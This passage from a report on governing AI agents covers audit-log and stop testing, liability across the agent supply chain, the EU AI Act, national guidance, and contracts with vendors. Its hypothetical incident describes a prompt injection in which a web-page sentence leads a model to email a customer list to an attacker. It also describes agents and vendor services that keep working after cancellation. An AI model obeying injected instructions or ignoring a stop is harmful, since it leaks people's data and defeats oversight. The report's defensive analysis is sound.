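To test the record, the company can pick ten past actions at random and ask someone who wasn't involved to answer the five questions about each. MCP Security Standard's *Comprehensive Audit Logging*, a set of draft requirements outside the MCP specification, includes a similar test, in which a search of the log must show who accessed what and when. The tester should include an action by a delegate, a call the gateway refused and a fact that came from memory. She should also alter one old entry in a copy of the log and confirm that the hash check finds it. Nwodo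 and Garg also recommend testing the logging system under load, since one task can produce dozens of calls.

A test of the stop procedure needs work that is harmless but visible. In a test environment, the company can give the agent a tool that writes the time to a file every ten seconds, and then arrange for the agent to start:

- a script that calls the tool in a loop
- a second copy of the agent that holds the same token and can reach the server without the gateway
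- a long-running task on a server that acknowledges cancellation and ignores it
- a delegate that has passed part of its work to another agent

Someone then uses the stop switch without warning the team, and the last time written by each part shows when it really stopped.

| Measure | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| Time from the stop to the last action by any part | A token or task lasts too long, or a service ignores revocation. |
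| Share of running tasks and delegates that the team found | The host isn't storing identifiers, or delegates aren't reporting their own delegates. |
| Share of reversible actions that the team reversed correctly | The log lacks details, or nobody has the access needed to undo the work. |
| Number of unrelated agents that stopped working | Several agents share a credential. |
| Time to answer the five questions | The records are missing or don't share an identifier. |

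The company should report the longest stopping time as well as the average. If nine parts stop within ten seconds and one continues for a day, the average is about two and a half hours, which is far from the stopping time of any part. The company should repeat the test whenever it adds a server or a delegate, because either may add a token or task that outlasts all the others.

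## Assigning responsibility among developers, operators and users

A company can revoke its own agent's tokens, but only the vendor can end a task running on the vendor's computers. Law and contract determine whether the vendor has to end it and how quickly.

Shavit and colleagues' 2023 white paper divided responsibility among a model developer, a system deployer and a user. It had no role for the operator of an MCP server or the owner of a second agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes a longer chain in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): model developers, platform providers, tool providers, firms that build agents, the deployer and end users. One organization may fill several of these roles. The chain still has no separate role for a second agent's owner, although IMDA gives advice on agents that outside parties supply.

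### A report sent to a stranger

Suppose the company had bought the report agent from a software firm instead of building it. In January the agent sends the year-end report to a stranger, with the customer list attached. An investigation finds that five parties contributed:

- The research vendor's agent copied a sentence from a web page into its price artifact. The sentence told the reader to attach the customer list.
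- The developer's model followed that instruction.
- An outside MCP server that supplies investors' contact details returned an address that an attacker had registered.
- The firm that built the agent had turned off approval for any recipient in the contact directory.
- The company kept that default, and it had given the agent access to both customer records and email.

| Party | What it could have done | Evidence it may hold | Source of its duty |
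|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Made the model more resistant to injected instructions | Test results for that model version | Its service terms, and the EU's documentation rules for general-purpose models |
| Agent builder | Left approval on by default | The history of the default setting | Its sales contract |
| Tool operator | Verified the change of address | Who changed the address, and when | Its terms of service, which may promise very little |
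| Research vendor | Returned prices as numbers only | The pages its agent visited | Its contract with the company |
| Deploying company | Required approval for new recipients and blocked customer lists | The execution path, policy decisions and approvals | Data protection law, and its promises to customers |

The company has the greatest responsibility to the customers but can't see the most useful evidence. Only the tool operator can find out who changed the address, and it may have no obligation to tell anyone. If the list contains personal data, the company generally has to notify the regulator under the GDPR within 72 hours of discovering the leak, even if the vendor hasn't found its logs by then. The exception is a leak that is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

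The finance employee who started the task saw only the words "Report sent". Under IMDA's suggested division, users should follow company policy, attend training and report faults. These duties would not have helped her catch the email, because she never saw it.

Whoever controls a setting should be responsible for it, while the deploying company should answer to outsiders for the whole result. IMDA also holds deployers accountable for what their agents do. The company should bear this responsibility even when it knows little about the model, because it decided to give the same agent access to customer records and email. It can still claim compensation from the builder for an unsafe default.

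The company also has to assign responsibility to particular people on its staff. In one of IMDA's case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts internal reports among four groups. The owner of the use case is accountable for whether the system is appropriate and properly supervised. A risk team advises on access rights, the development team maintains the guardrails and watches for model changes, and subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. A similar division would have made someone at the company responsible for questioning the builder's default.

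### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain safety-related systems in regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, evaluating workers and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Sending financial reports to investors isn't a listed use, so the report agent normally falls outside these duties, however much harm one of its emails could do.

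The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Papers written before the EU amended the Act in July 2026 still give the original date.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

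| What the company does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Adds an exchange-rate tool to the report agent | It remains a deployer, because the agent still isn't high-risk. |
| Uses the report agent to rank sales staff for bonuses | It becomes the provider of a high-risk system. |
| Sells a bought recruitment agent under its own name | It becomes the provider, though a contract may divide the work differently. |
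| Gives a recruitment agent a social media search tool that its provider never assessed | It becomes the provider if the tool affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. |
| Adds a tool that the provider's assessment already covered | It generally remains a deployer. |

The change of purpose in the second row is easy to miss. A sales director could ask for the ranking in one sentence, and the agent might produce it from customer records it can already read. The host would load the same definition as before, so the hash would still match. The company needs a written limit on the agent's purpose and someone to check a sample of requests against it.

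While running, an agent may discover tools that did not exist when the provider assessed the system. Adding such a tool could be a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The provider could probably assess a class of tools in advance, such as read-only tools from the deployer's registry, and state that its assessment covers no others. A closed registry would then help to show which company is the provider.

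A company that becomes a provider has to set up risk management, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider must supply information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026 to help companies and regulators decide which systems are high-risk. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines are not strictly binding but are likely to influence regulators.

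The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The agent that ranks sales staff would therefore still be high-risk if an approval screen were added. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

According to Enzai, a company that works on AI governance, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote them. For example, a firm might sell a general office agent under a contract that forbids using it for recruitment, but show it ranking job applicants in an advertisement. Enzai warns that the contract wouldn't protect a deployer who relied on it either.

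The Act also calls for guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. Those questions may be harder than classification for agents whose tools change often.

### Logs, human oversight and incidents

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Providers and deployers must each generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a recruitment agent hands part of its work to a vendor's agent, the deployer may control only the recruitment agent's logs. The Act doesn't prescribe a common format that would let an investigator combine them with the vendor's logs.

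Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, reject its output and stop it safely. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An approval button alone would be weak evidence of such oversight. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, so a deployer should also measure what its reviewers catch. A stop button that halts the host but leaves a vendor's agent running would also fall short of the rule's purpose, even if it worked as designed.

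Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. Latvijas Banka reports that the Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template, separate from the template for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Deployers will often discover an incident first, so they should agree with providers beforehand on whom to contact and which records to send.

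### Whether the Act fits agents

The Act's definition of an AI system covers systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent that sends email easily fits it. The Future Society, a policy organization, argued in its 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* that the Act applies to agents even though its drafters did not design it for them.

The Act's duties may not suit the risks agents pose. It generally determines whether a system is high-risk from its intended purpose, but much of an agent's danger comes from what it can access. A simple program that ranks job applications can face the full set of duties, while an agent that can read every customer record and email anyone may face none of them. The assessment also happens mainly before the system goes into service, when nobody knows which tools and other agents it will later find.

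A rule based on access alone would treat an agent that sorts holiday photographs the same as one that screens tenants if both could read files and send email. Regulating by purpose avoids this and lets a company know its duties before it builds anything. The Act is therefore usable for an agent with one stable job, such as recruitment, but it is a poor guide for a general office agent, and the company has to fill much of that gap with its own controls.

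### Guidance from five countries, Singapore and NIST

The most detailed official advice on security is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. Singapore's framework covers more of how a company is organized and includes case studies. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

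Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST plans to support industry-led standards, help remove barriers to compatible protocols and fund research. The initiative's February description doesn't include instructions for configuring an agent, although NIST has since set out tenets for agent identity.

| Matter | Five-country guidance | Singapore's framework | NIST's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
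| Identity | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and refuse any agent missing from a trusted registry. | Give each agent a unique identity linked to a person, department or supervising agent. | Research on agent authentication and identity |
| Tools | Permit only approved tools and versions, and verify them regularly. | Permit only trusted MCP servers, and give each agent the fewest tools it needs. | Security evaluations to inform protocol design |
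| Memory | Monitor how agents use memory. | Limit the memory that agents share. | No specific advice |
| Delegation | Set an expiry time and record the chain of grants. | Keep authority temporary, non-transferable and normally no wider than the user's own. | Research on secure interactions between agents |
| Stopping | Allow interruption and rollback, and reduce permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour. | Be able to take agents offline, and match the response to the severity of the alert. | No specific advice |
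| Legal force | General advice | Voluntary | Voluntary guidelines |

The agencies' guidance starts from a stricter position, recommending that organizations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this literally would not let the report agent read customer records. But the guidance also includes controls for high-stakes actions, which suggests that the agencies expect some organizations to use agents for riskier tasks. Those that do can treat the controls as a minimum.

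The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add human approval when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents deserves caution, because agents that run the same model and read the same web page may all accept the same injected instruction. Their agreement is useful only if they have different information or apply different checks.

The agencies also direct their design advice mainly to developers, their development advice to developers and vendors, and their deployment and operation advice to vendors and operators. In the January incident, the advice to include human control points would have been mainly for the builder, and the advice on approving costly actions mainly for the company. The agencies recommend that system designers or operators decide when an agent needs approval, so each could assume the other has done it.

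Under IMDA's rule that authority should be non-transferable, an agent should not give another agent a copy of its token. The rule is still compatible with delegation through token exchange, in which an authorization server issues each agent a new, narrower token. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent acts independently or for a particular user. It acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty when one agent serves several people with different permissions.

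Neither document covers memory in much detail. The agencies treat it mainly as something attackers can exploit, and IMDA warns that persistent memory increases the harm from an agent with access to sensitive data. They don't explain how to label a saved fact with its source, when to let it expire or how to find remaining copies after deleting it. Neither document sets a time limit for stopping an agent or explains what to do when an outside agent acknowledges a cancellation but carries on.

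None of the three creates a legal duty by itself. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organizations in Singapore remain legally accountable for their agents. A customer, insurer or court could also use official guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care, so a company that departs from that guidance should record why.

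### What developers disclose

A deployer can follow this guidance only if it knows how the agent works. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

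A developer may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety. The sample consisted of prominent products, so it may not represent the small firms that build agents for particular industries. Several developers have released new models since then.

A developer might publish thorough tests of a model, but those tests wouldn't show that the builder of an agent using the model had turned off approval for known contacts. A buyer should ask for tests of the complete agent, with the tools, memory settings and defaults it will use.

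### Who governs MCP and A2A

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both MCP and A2A. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it in December 2025 with MCP as one of its first projects, and its leading members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation as a separate project in June 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation announced in 2026 that A2A was joining. The foundation's governing board handles money, membership and the admission of new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the protocol's technical direction.

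Moving the protocols to a foundation makes it hard for any single company to close them or change them to suit its own products. But the foundation is not a regulator, so it can't fine a careless operator of an MCP server or order a vendor to hand over logs.

Supporters of industry-led standards can point to their speed. MCP's maintainers published four revisions in the 20 months after its first release, and several fixed security weaknesses that developers had found in use. A formal international standard often takes two or three years. The people who write the software also know which rules they can implement, and anyone can read and comment on the proposals. NIST's initiative relies on this approach, with NIST hosting meetings, analysing gaps and writing voluntary guidelines, while the US National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects.

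The main objection is that the companies writing the standards profit when more people adopt them. They have less reason to add a rule that slows adoption or makes their own failures easier to prove, and the customers whose records might leak have no say in the standards. MCP, for example, has no common audit format. Its maintainers have a fair reason to keep the base protocol simple, but much of the harm from a missing record falls on outsiders.

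When two companies' message formats don't match, both lose business, so they have good reason to fix the problem themselves. A vendor has less reason to keep logs, because the harm from missing logs falls mostly on its customers and the people they serve. Regulators and large buyers should therefore set the minimum for records, incident reports and stopping times, and let the protocol projects work out the formats. China's planned national system for agent identities would give the state a larger role, but a single authority may be slower to correct a mistake.

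### What contracts can add

A contract can impose duties that neither the protocols nor the law imposes. IMDA recommends settling each party's obligations on security, performance and data protection. If gaps remain, the company should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. The terms for the research vendor might be as follows.

| Gap | Possible term |
|---|---|
| The vendor can change its agent without notice. | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model or data source, and the company may test it first. |
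| The vendor's agent may pass work to others. | The vendor needs consent, and its subcontractors must accept the same terms. |
| The vendor holds part of the record. | It keeps the company's trace ID and a list of sources for a year, and supplies them within a day of an incident. |
| The agent may ignore a cancellation. | Work stops within ten minutes, and the company doesn't pay for later purchases. |
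| The company may learn of a leak too late. | The vendor reports any suspected leak within 24 hours. |
| The vendor may keep company data. | It uses the data only for the task and deletes it afterwards. |

The company should test these terms before it depends on them. It can cancel a harmless task without warning and measure how long the vendor takes to stop it, then ask for the log of a task from six months earlier.

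Contracts work less well with parties that won't negotiate. A small company usually has to accept a large model developer's standard terms, and a free MCP server may come with no promises. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its components, but it exempts suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence. If such a tool fails, the company using it may find that no supplier is obliged to help.

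In those cases the company has to reduce what the other party can do. IMDA suggests looking for a different supplier, building the agent in-house or keeping sensitive data away from it. Another of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD, confines the agents in its vendors' software to each vendor's own system by default. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, allowed no MCP servers in the first phase of its coding assistants, then began preparing a list of approved ones. For the contact directory in the January incident, the company could keep its own copy of investors' addresses and require a finance employee to confirm every change.
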